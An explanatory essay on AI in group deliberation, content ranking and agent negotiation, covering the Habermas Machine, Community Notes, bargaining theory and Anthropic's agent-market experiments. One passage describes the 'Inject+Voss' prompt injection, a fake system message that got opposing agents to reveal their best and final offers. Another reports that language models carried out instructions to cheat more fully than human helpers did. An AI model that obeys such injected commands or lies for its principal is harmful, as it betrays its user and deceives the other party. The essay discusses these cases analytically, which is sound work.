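*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several criticisms from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised to reach consensus, so a machine that searches for the most agreeable statement may undermine the kind of discussion he valued. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. She and Oleart also object that such tools treat political conflicts as technical problems.

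Tessler and colleagues had already partly answered Volpe. A group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. But the machine ranks statements by predicted endorsement, and a vague statement may offend fewer people than a precise description of their disagreement.

Private mediation also gives up some of what people gain by meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, an essay on the Communications of the ACM website, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Two neighbours who settle a dispute face to face may trust each other more in the next one, but they probably won't if they each typed a paragraph to a machine instead.

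*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by a person, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements and often liked them, but they had already agreed to take part. If the people who stay away differ politically from those who join, even a fair mediator will produce an unrepresentative result.

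It is also uncertain how well the method works with large groups. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), warns that a statement meant to please a thousand people might be short and bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the machine had invented some of the opinions behind it. The paper suggests a remedy, still only a proposal, in which 1,000 residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

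The predicted rankings may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Language models can misjudge people who write in non-standard English, and in this system, misjudging someone's opinion has the same effect as miscounting their vote. The follow-up suggests showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct any mistakes.

*Habermolt* (2026), which builds on the Habermas Machine, points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them.

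### Why no voting rule is neutral

The voting rule in the Habermas Machine looks like a technical detail, but the choice of rule can determine the outcome. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have to decide what to do with an empty plot on their street:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Garden | Playground | Car park |
| Ben | Playground | Car park | Garden |
| Cleo | Car park | Garden | Playground |

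Ana and Cleo prefer the garden to the playground. Ana and Ben prefer the playground to the car park. Ben and Cleo prefer the car park to the garden. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three people would prefer another option. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

If the three vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order decides the result. If they first choose between the garden and the playground, the garden wins but then loses to the car park. Starting with the playground and the car park gives the garden the final win, because the playground wins the first vote and then loses to the garden.

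In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a method must turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Three modest requirements seem reasonable:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
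- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem states that no method can meet all three. A designer has to give one up or accept that the method sometimes fails to produce a ranking.

Most practical voting rules give up the second requirement. One is the Schulze method, which the follow-up gives as an example of a rule for the Habermas Machine. When three options form a cycle, it picks the option that loses by the smallest margin. Suppose seven neighbours vote. Three share Ana's ranking, two share Ben's and two share Cleo's. The garden beats the playground 5–2, the playground beats the car park 5–2, and the car park beats the garden 4–3. The garden has the narrowest loss, so it wins. But if somebody takes the playground off the list, the car park beats the garden 4–3 and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about either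 option.

This matters for AI mediation because a language model writes the list of candidates. Protection against near-identical statements doesn't help, since a playground is not a near-copy of a garden. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may feel the candidates represent them badly even when the count is fair, and that the original system had no special mechanism for making the candidates diverse.

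Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, so one way around it is to ask people how strongly they feel about each option. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Ana, 10 to Ben and 1 to Cleo, while another is worth 6 to each. The first has the higher total, 21 against 18, but the second gives the worst-off person 6 rather than 1. Researchers tried both standards, the total and the position of the most dissatisfied person, in a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Using scores this way also requires Ana's 10 to mean the same as Ben's, and people can gain by exaggerating. If Cleo knows that the designers add up the scores, she can claim that the second plan is worth 60 to her. Tessler and colleagues chose rankings partly for these reasons.

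### Community Notes and bridging

Another way to combine opinions is to give special weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Researchers call this bridging. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. X shows a note publicly only if it scores well enough.

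The scoring uses a simple form of machine learning. *Birdwatch* (2022) introduced the model, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give to note *n* as

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

*μ* is the general level of ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generously this user tends to rate notes. The product *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is large when the user and the note share a viewpoint and negative when they have opposing viewpoints. *i*ₙ is the remaining support, which measures the note's helpfulness regardless of viewpoint. The program finds the values that make the predictions best fit the actual ratings, and X shows the note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40.

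An invented example shows how this differs from a majority vote. "Helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, *μ* is 0.5, and no user is unusually generous or strict. One camp has 900 raters with *f*ᵤ = 1, and the other has 100 with *f*ᵤ = −1.

| Note | Large camp rating it helpful | Small camp rating it helpful | All raters | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
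| Bridging | 80% | 100% | 82% | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The partisan note has more supporters, but the model attributes all their support to viewpoint, so the note stays hidden. The bridging note just reaches the threshold. In practice the scores are lower, because the fitting also penalises large numbers. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), this penalty is five times heavier for *i*ᵤ and *i*ₙ than for the viewpoint terms, so the program tends to attribute support to viewpoint where it can, rather than to a note's general score.

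The program finds whichever difference in viewpoint best explains how people vote, and anyone can check its decisions with the public code and data, according to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024). Nobody tells it who is on the left or the right. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X keeps the viewpoint score to a single number to avoid reading patterns into too little data, and that X expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. A single number captures only one difference, so if people are split over a war or a vaccine along some other line, agreement between the two main camps may not bridge that split.

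The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares the system across languages, cites emerging evidence that the notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some domains. But the algorithm measures agreement, so an inaccurate note can be rated helpful if both camps share a false belief.

Speed and coverage are weaker points. A note can't appear until enough people from both camps have rated it, and readers may see the post long before then. In the early data, half of all notes had four or fewer ratings, and *Birdwatch* found that most notes were highly polarised. A bridging rule hides polarised notes even when they are true, so posts on the most divisive subjects will often have no note.

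The system also gives raters an incentive to guess how others will rate a note. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that when a note's score falls low enough, the system may count this against its author and those who rated it helpful. That discourages careless ratings, but it may also discourage raters from supporting a correct note they expect to score low.

Meta has adopted a similar program with a bridging algorithm. The idea could also help public deliberation. In their follow-up, Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants could challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion, and a system like theirs could select the corrections with broad support.

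### Changing what people see

Bridging is used to select the notes shown under a post, but ranking algorithms determine which posts people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a different ranking would change how Americans feel about the other party.

The experiments didn't require X's cooperation. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party. In one experiment, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs far down the feed. In another, it inserted extra posts that met the same threshold. Control groups kept their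 normal feed.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
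| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Two points is small on a 100-point scale, though, and both intervals nearly reach zero. The result is more convincing because the effects point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts are the cause, and because surveys inside the feed showed changes of similar size. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

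People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey. Nobody knows whether the extra warmth lasts longer, or whether people who feel two points warmer are any more willing to compromise.

The experiment found no significant change in how much time people spent on X or how often they shared posts. This weakens the commercial objection that such a ranking would reduce use of the platform, although a larger study might detect a small loss. A harder objection is that someone has to decide what counts as hostile. In this experiment, a research team listed what counted and a language model applied the list. A platform that did the same for everyone would be making a political judgement on behalf of millions of users.

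Earlier experiments on social media feeds produced mixed results. Showing people more from the other political side reduced hostility in one study and increased it in another. Replacing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with chronological order during the 2020 election had no detectable effect on polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that these changes were too blunt, because a post from the other party may be a thoughtful argument or an insult.

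### Letting a machine suggest the words

AI can also intervene in conversations. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired people for divisive political conversations online and gave one person in some pairs an assistant that suggested better ways to phrase messages. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, 2025), and the writer could accept, change or ignore them. People whose partners had the assistant rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side changed its policy position, whereas groups that used the Habermas Machine did converge.

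Even very simple suggestions affect how people see each other. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs discuss a policy issue in a chat program. They randomly chose who would see "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that many messaging apps offer. People who saw smart replies used them for about one message in seven.

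Partners judged a person to be more cooperative the more she used smart replies, probably because the suggestions were unusually positive in tone. But they judged her to be less cooperative the more they suspected her of using them. These suspicions were only weakly related to actual use, so some people were judged less cooperative because of replies they had written themselves.

The evidence that smart replies help is of a stronger kind than the evidence that suspecting a partner of using them does harm. Hohenstein and colleagues randomly assigned access to smart replies, so they could estimate the effect of using them, although the margin of error was wide. They couldn't randomly assign suspicion, and someone may suspect her partner of using canned replies because she already finds him cold.

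In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Hohenstein and colleagues varied the tone of the suggestions. Negative suggestions led to more negative conversations than positive ones did. Whoever chooses the suggestions can therefore shift the mood of a conversation without either person noticing.

A language model may harm cooperation when people know it is involved. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 3,552 people play two-player games in an online experiment. Fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all declined in games that involved a language model. Designers therefore face a dilemma about disclosure, because people may benefit most from help that their partners don't know about, but a tool that depends on concealment could badly damage trust if those partners find out.

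### Bots that help by making mistakes

The machines in these studies worked with language. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) added much simpler machines to groups of people and found that a little randomness in the machines' behaviour could help everyone.

The experiment placed people in networks of 20. Each person chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded if no two neighbours had the same colour within five minutes. Players could see only their own neighbours. They all earned more for a faster solution, so this was a game of pure common interest.

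Groups often got stuck with two neighbours sharing a colour and no player able to improve matters by changing alone. To get unstuck, someone had to make things temporarily worse, which sensible players were reluctant to do.

In some networks, three bots replaced three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour that reduced its own conflicts if it could, except that it picked a colour at random 0%, 10% or 30% of the time, depending on the condition. The bots had either the most connected positions, the least connected ones or random ones. Of the nine combinations, only bots in the most connected positions with 10% randomness clearly helped. They cut the median time from 232 seconds to 103, and 85% of groups finished in time, compared with 67% of groups without bots.

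One success among nine could be luck, but a test of all the conditions together also found a difference. In another experiment with 340 people who knew about the bots, the groups did about equally well.

The bots also changed how people played with each other. Bots with no randomness made the people around them more rigid, and groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots with 30% randomness unsettled the whole network. Bots with 10% randomness made well-connected people more willing to experiment and others steadier, which reduced conflicts even between people with no link to a bot. The more random the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours. A machine that helps a group may therefore irritate its members, and a developer who went by user ratings might remove the behaviour that helped.

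The colour game contains no temptation to defect. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* by Shirado and Christakis (2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game, in which each person does better by contributing nothing. This time the most effective bots intervened in people's choice of partners, changing who was connected to whom. Cooperation usually decays in such games, but here it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. Like the players, the bots had only local information.

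### Why obedient cooperators don't help

If cooperation is contagious, a government might try to spread it by requiring every AI agent to cooperate. Hintze and Adami tested this in computer simulations in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2024). The people were also simulated by programs, and each program's probability of cooperating evolved over thousands of generations according to its payoffs.

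In the game, each of five players can put $1 into a pot. The pot grows by a factor *r*, and all five share it equally. Suppose *r* is 3. A player who contributes adds $3 to the pot and gets back 60 cents, so she loses 40 cents whether or not the others contribute. Replacing some of the others with machines that always contribute makes her richer, but it doesn't change her choice. The simulations confirmed this. Total cooperation rose only because the machines cooperated, and the other players behaved as before.

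Letting the players control the agents was no better. They evolved to set the agents to cooperate while they themselves defected.

What worked was having the agents copy the player. If two of her four neighbours do whatever she does, her contribution brings in theirs as well. The pot grows by $9, her share of that is $1.80, and she gains 80 cents after paying her dollar. In general, if a share *ρ* of the *k* other players are mimics, contributing pays when

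*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(*ρk* + 1).

In a group of five, *r* must be at least 5 when none of the neighbours are mimics, 1.67 when half are, and 1 when all are, at which point the dilemma disappears.

The logic is close to tit-for-tat, except that these agents match a player's tendency in the same round. They know that tendency perfectly because the programmers built it in, whereas real agents would have to guess it from past behaviour. The simulations also leave out the agents' owners. When an agent contributes a dollar, its owner loses that dollar, just as Ana loses time when her car gives way.

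The simulated players respond only to payoffs, so they can't show whether people would imitate a generous machine, feel ashamed of exploiting it or resent one that retaliates. The experiments with real people suggest that such reactions matter, because the random bots changed how players treated one another even though the payoffs stayed the same.

AI may also influence cooperation by judging how people behave. Reputation works only if people agree on who has behaved well, and some people now ask language models to judge that. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions in social dilemmas, then used a mathematical model to study how much cooperation would survive in populations that followed the language models' norms. The level of cooperation may depend on whether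 a norm excuses people who refuse to help a known free rider.

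## What changes when each person has an AI agent of their own?

A mediator such as the Habermas Machine serves everyone in the group, while a personal agent serves one person. Suppose Ben buys a self-driving car too. The next time Ana's car needs to cross his lane, the two cars will work out the merge on their owners' behalf.

All three kinds of cooperation now happen within a few seconds. Ana and Ben have each told a car what they want, which is cooperation between a person and an AI. The cars signal and make way for each other, which is cooperation between AIs. Ana and Ben are the ones who gain or lose, so the merge is also cooperation between two people with AI's help. All three kinds also occur when two agents haggle over a second-hand bike or a salary. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues predicted that as AI improved, people's machines would do more of the dealing for them.

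### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues call the relationship between a principal and her agent vertical, because her wishes take priority over the agent's. Ana and Ben's relationship is horizontal, because both are principals and the wishes of both count. In their account, research on AI alignment and human-machine interaction deals mostly with vertical coordination, while cooperative AI centers on horizontal coordination and takes the parties' goals as given.

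If alignment succeeds completely, Ana's agent does well exactly when Ana does. Ana and her agent then have pure common interest, like the person and the robot in an assistance game, but Ana's conflict with Ben is as large as before.

AI agents seem to work together more easily in a hierarchy than as peers. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and response, but stumble when they have to treat each other as lasting peers with their own goals.

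The distinction also shows a weakness in sorting cooperation by whether the parties are people or AIs. Knowing whom each AI serves is more useful for predicting what can go wrong. A lead programming agent and its helper are both AIs, but their relationship is vertical. When Ana asks an airline's chatbot for a refund, their relationship is horizontal, because the chatbot works for the airline. Getting better at inferring Ana's wishes might help the chatbot refuse her more skilfully.

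### Organisations

The three pairings do not treat organisations separately, although much of the world's cooperation is between firms or between states. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of pandemics, where countries would gain from an agreement to share medical supplies, but each is under great pressure to break the agreement once an outbreak begins.

Companies were also early to delegate bargaining to AI. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Walmart began using software from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. MIT Sloan (2026) names Maersk and Vodafone as other users of AI negotiators.

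A company's agent has a harder vertical problem than Ana's, because a company contains many people who want different things. If the purchasing manager earns a bonus for low prices but the factory needs parts on time, an agent that follows the manager's instructions perfectly may bargain the price so low that the supplier delivers late. The company has to settle this horizontal problem among its own staff before anyone can say what a loyal agent would do.

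### Is a loyal agent enough?

Suppose the vertical problem is solved, so that Ana and Ben each have a perfectly loyal agent. If the agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both still defect, and Ana and Ben get 0 each when they could have had 1 each.

Ana and Ben would both have done better with less loyal agents. When an agent cooperates, its own principal's payoff falls by 0.5 and the other person's rises by 1.5. An agent that weights the other person's payoff by *w* cooperates if 1.5*w* is more than 0.5, or *w* is more than one third. If both have such a considerate agent, each gets 1. But if only Ana has one, she gets −0.5 and Ben gets 1.5. Choosing between a considerate agent and a loyal one is therefore also a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both people choose the loyal one.

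The usual reply is that capable agents would negotiate a better game instead of just playing the one in front of them. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's rights are clear, the parties will reach the arrangement with the greatest joint value. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, applied this to personal agents in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, arguing that they could lower the cost of negotiation enough for people to settle many disputes that are now too small or too complicated to bargain over. The contract experiments of Tewolde and colleagues give this some support, because language models that nearly always defected without contracts cooperated most of the time once they could draft binding ones.

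Three objections remain that greater skill doesn't remove. The first is that an agent's promise has little credibility without the free enforcement that those experiments assumed. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made a similar argument about war. Two rational states may fight even though a settlement would leave both better off, because neither can trust the other to keep to it. Dafoe and colleagues complain that alignment research has given too little attention to bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment.

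Private information is another obstacle, partly because each agent is loyal to its own person. Suppose Ben is selling a bike to Ana. The bike is worth between $0 and $100 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only their own value. Their agents name prices at the same time, and if Ana's is at least as high as Ben's, they trade at the midpoint. If both agents named the true values, the bike would be sold whenever Ana valued it more than Ben did. But Ana's agent can get her a lower price by naming less than the bike is worth to her, and Ben's agent can get him a higher price by naming more than it is worth to him.

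In the standard solution, when the bike is worth *v* to Ana and *c* to Ben, her agent offers ⅔*v* + 8.33 and his asks ⅔*c* + 25. If it is worth $70 to her and $50 to him, she offers $55, he asks $58.33, and they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total. They trade only if Ana values the bike at least $25 more than Ben does. On average, the missed trades lose about 16% of the possible gains.

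Better bargaining can't recover that loss. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two ranges of values overlap in this way, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Without a subsidy, no voluntary procedure does better in this example than the one above. Agents might avoid this limit if they could prove to each other what their principals want. But Ana could still gain by telling her own agent that the bike is worth less to her than it is.

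The last objection is that the parties may have to choose among several good agreements. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to Ana and 2 to Ben, and another is worth 5 to each. Ana's agent holds out for the first because its total is higher, and Ben's holds out for the second because it benefits both people equally. If neither gives way, both people get nothing. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Riché and colleagues found that learning agents could cooperate reliably when they shared an idea of fairness but still fail with partners that had learned a different one.

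So alignment isn't enough, though it matters a great deal because a deal between disloyal agents might not benefit Ana or Ben at all. Krier's argument is strongest where the main obstacle to a deal is the time and effort of talking. For example, two neighbours who have never found time to discuss a shared fence probably need an easier way to negotiate more than a new theory of bargaining.

### A tournament of negotiators

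Vaccaro, who also led the analyses of human-AI teams, and her colleagues tested how agents bargain in a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. According to MIT Sloan, entrants came from more than 40 countries and their agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, but the details below come from an earlier version of the paper, based on about 120,000 negotiations.

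Entrants wrote instructions for an agent, and every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios. One was over the price of a chair, where every extra dollar for the seller came from the buyer. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues at once, so some deals were better for both sides than others.

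Such gains come from trading concessions. Suppose the rent is worth up to 6 points to the landlord and 2 to the tenant, while the moving date is worth up to 2 to the landlord and 6 to the tenant. If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 4 points. If the landlord gets his way on the rent and the tenant gets hers on the date, each gets 6.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm agents reached agreement more often in every scenario. In scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value for the two sides together.

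When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold agents, and dominant agents earned more. Warmth still helped overall because a failed negotiation earns nothing. For example, an agent that settles 80% of the time for 5 points averages 4, while one that holds out for 7 and settles half the time averages 3.5. One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that its opponents often walked away, so it struggled to get much for itself.

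Warmth and dominance can go together. The same report describes "Therapist 2.0", an agent whose author told it to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. It did well on every measure. These findings are correlations, though, because nobody assigned warmth at random. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

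The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by reasoning step by step about its goals, how much each issue mattered, what the other side probably wanted and when to walk away. It also had safeguards to keep this analysis from its opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, and still left its counterparts among the most satisfied.

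Another agent, "Inject+Voss", claimed the most value of all by a method that would not work on a person. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction and told the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. It promised that the answers "will not be visible to me". This is prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that a model is supposed to treat only as information. Inject+Voss could then hold out for the best and final offer, which it had already seen. It ranked in the bottom 4% for its counterparts' satisfaction, so it did not win the overall prize.

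The agents that fell for this trick served their principals badly because they were gullible, not because they were disloyal. GPT-4o-mini was already a cheap model at the time of the competition, and stronger models may resist such a crude attack. Vaccaro and colleagues also examined only single encounters, so they couldn't test whether a reputation for such tricks would hurt an agent in later ones.

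Agents can also bargain badly without anyone tricking them. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators. People adapted their offers to the situation and to what they learned about the other side, while the models tended to start from the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible and stay fixed on particular points. The models did this regardless of their bargaining power.

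### Used bikes and summer books

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models trade their real belongings in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices and in what style. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel, with no set protocol and without consulting their users.

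The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods. The average fairness rating for a deal was close to 4, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the participants, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic ran three other markets at the same time with the same people and goods. In two of the four markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest at the time. The participants didn't know this.

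| Outcome | Effect of having Opus and not Haiku | Could it easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | No |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 7 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | No |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | No |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | Yes |

The median item cost $12, so a difference of $2.50 is large. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates come only from completed deals, so they may overstate how much better Opus haggled if it was also better at finding promising partners.

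Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to find them a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that researchers could check how well the agents predicted their preferences. The agents ordered pairs of these books the same way as their users 61% of the time.

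Ten books make 45 pairs, and a typical agent got about 27 of them right, while guessing would have gotten half. Anthropic reasonably considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a weak basis for choosing on someone's behalf. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their users.

The vertical problem was the larger one in this market, but that might not hold elsewhere. The participants were colleagues giving away books, with little reason to deceive each other, and all the agents were Claude models. Two companies disputing a contract would probably know quite well what they wanted and trust each other much less.

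### Does delegating make people less honest?

Someone who haggles through an AI agent can ask for a good result and never find out how the agent got it, whereas in person she would have to tell any lies herself. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether this difference matters.

In the study's main task, people saw the roll of a die, reported the number and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, about 95% of the reports were honest. Others had a machine report for them. Honesty fell to about three quarters when people gave the machine explicit rules for what to report after each roll, and only 12–16% of people stayed honest when they just set a dial between accuracy and profit.

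The explicit rules made people spell out the lie, for example "report a six when the roll is one". The dial let them ask for money and leave the lying to the machine. Telling an agent "Get me the best price you can" is closer to using the dial, because it states a goal without saying how to reach it.

In later experiments, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, to either a language model or another person. They didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more often than they asked a person to, but the models were far more likely than the human helpers to carry out an instruction to cheat fully. Warnings built into the system reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Warnings that forbade the specific kind of cheating worked best, and general appeals to ethics were less effective.

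The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. The cheating also took money from a research budget, whereas a negotiation has a person on the other side. That might make users more careful, though they might also feel that everyone is a little dishonest about the lowest price they would take. Even so, the experiments suggest that obedience can damage horizontal cooperation. If Ben knows that Ana's agent will say whatever she tells it to say, he has less reason to believe it when it tells the truth.

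### How hard should an agent bargain?

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference to what users got in Anthropic's two markets. Participants in Project Deal who asked for hard bargaining weren't significantly more likely to sell their goods, and they didn't pay less for what they bought. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found larger effects from users' instructions.

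Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* gives figures for the book test, which involved 201 employees. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless. The others were also told to make sure everyone left with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than the others, while agents running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than those on Haiku. The scores used Claude's own rankings of the books, so they measure how well agents got what they inferred their users wanted.

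The considerate agents therefore gave up very little on average, but their users might not have agreed to give up anything. Some would happily take their second choice so that a colleague didn't end up with nothing, while others would feel that an agent had no right to be generous with their book. One participant in Project Deal told his agent to be nice because he would be dealing with colleagues, and another told his to start with very low offers. A developer could let users choose how generous their agents are, within limits that protect the other side.

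Professions have long worked within such limits. A lawyer pushes for her client's interests but may not lie to the court or forge a document. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers represent a client and still respect fair outcomes. The company is working on what it calls "negotiating norms" for agents whose users' interests conflict. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and according to Clubic, Anthropic declined to comment.

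Anthropic is reportedly also considering how an agent should judge whether to trust other AI systems without growing ever more suspicious. The agents that fell for Inject+Voss trusted too much. But an agent that treats every statement as a trick can't make the kind of trade that the landlord and tenant made, because that trade depends on each side learning what the other cares about. A sensible minimum is for an agent to treat messages from the other side as claims to weigh and never as instructions to follow.

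### When should it check back?

In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but asking him one question would have prevented the purchase. The project's agents worked without consulting people, and Anthropic says it doesn't think real agents should work that way.

As in an assistance game, the agent should ask the user only when the risk of a wrong guess outweighs the burden of interrupting them. It should buy a $3 bag of ping-pong balls without asking, but ask before agreeing to a lease or a job offer, even if it is fairly sure what the user wants.

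The assistance game leaves out how pausing to ask the user affects a negotiation. Each pause gives the other side time to find another partner, and agents that bargain in seconds may have to wait hours for a person. But an agent that can't accept less than $60 without its user's approval has a credible reason to refuse $55. Human negotiators have long used the need for a boss's approval in the same way.

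Users can also set the limits in advance. Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude* describes shop assistants that suggest changes to a store but publish nothing until a person approves. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is considering digitally signed documents for negotiations, which would confirm a user's instructions and aims and the rules her agent must follow. Clubic compares these documents to a *mandat* in French law, which lets one person act in another's name only within the powers granted. The French Civil Code has had rules for such arrangements since 1804, but they assume that the representative is a person.

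A signed document would help Ben's agent know that Ana will stand by the deal, but it would harm her if it also revealed the most she would pay. The version Ben's side sees would have to prove what her agent may agree to in general without revealing her limit.

### Unequal agents

When human lawyers or brokers differ in skill, their clients often have some idea of it, if only from the fee. Participants in Project Deal had almost no idea of the difference between their AI agents. They rated deals made by Opus at 4.05 for fairness and those made by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's deals and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. People who can't tell that they got a bad deal won't know to complain or switch to a better agent.

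Ana gets a better price at Ben's expense, so most of the price advantage of a better model is money moved from one person to the other. If both sides of a deal change from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain of $2.68 and the buyer's saving of $2.45 nearly cancel out, and the price rises by about 23 cents. If Opus costs a dollar more per deal, the two sides face another Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gains by paying for Opus whatever the other does, but if both pay, the price barely changes and each is about a dollar worse off, with the extra money going to the company that sells the models.

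That calculation leaves out the extra deals. Opus users completed about two more each, and a trade that wouldn't otherwise have happened can benefit both sides. But some of those deals may have kept Haiku users from getting goods they wanted, and the experiment can't show how many did.

According to Vaccaro, whom Clubic and NDTV Profit cite from the *Financial Times*, agents could give skilled representation to people who never had the time or money for a negotiator. They could also widen existing gaps in bargaining power if the best ones go first to wealthier people. Clubic notes that OpenAI already reserves its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to two of its paid plans.

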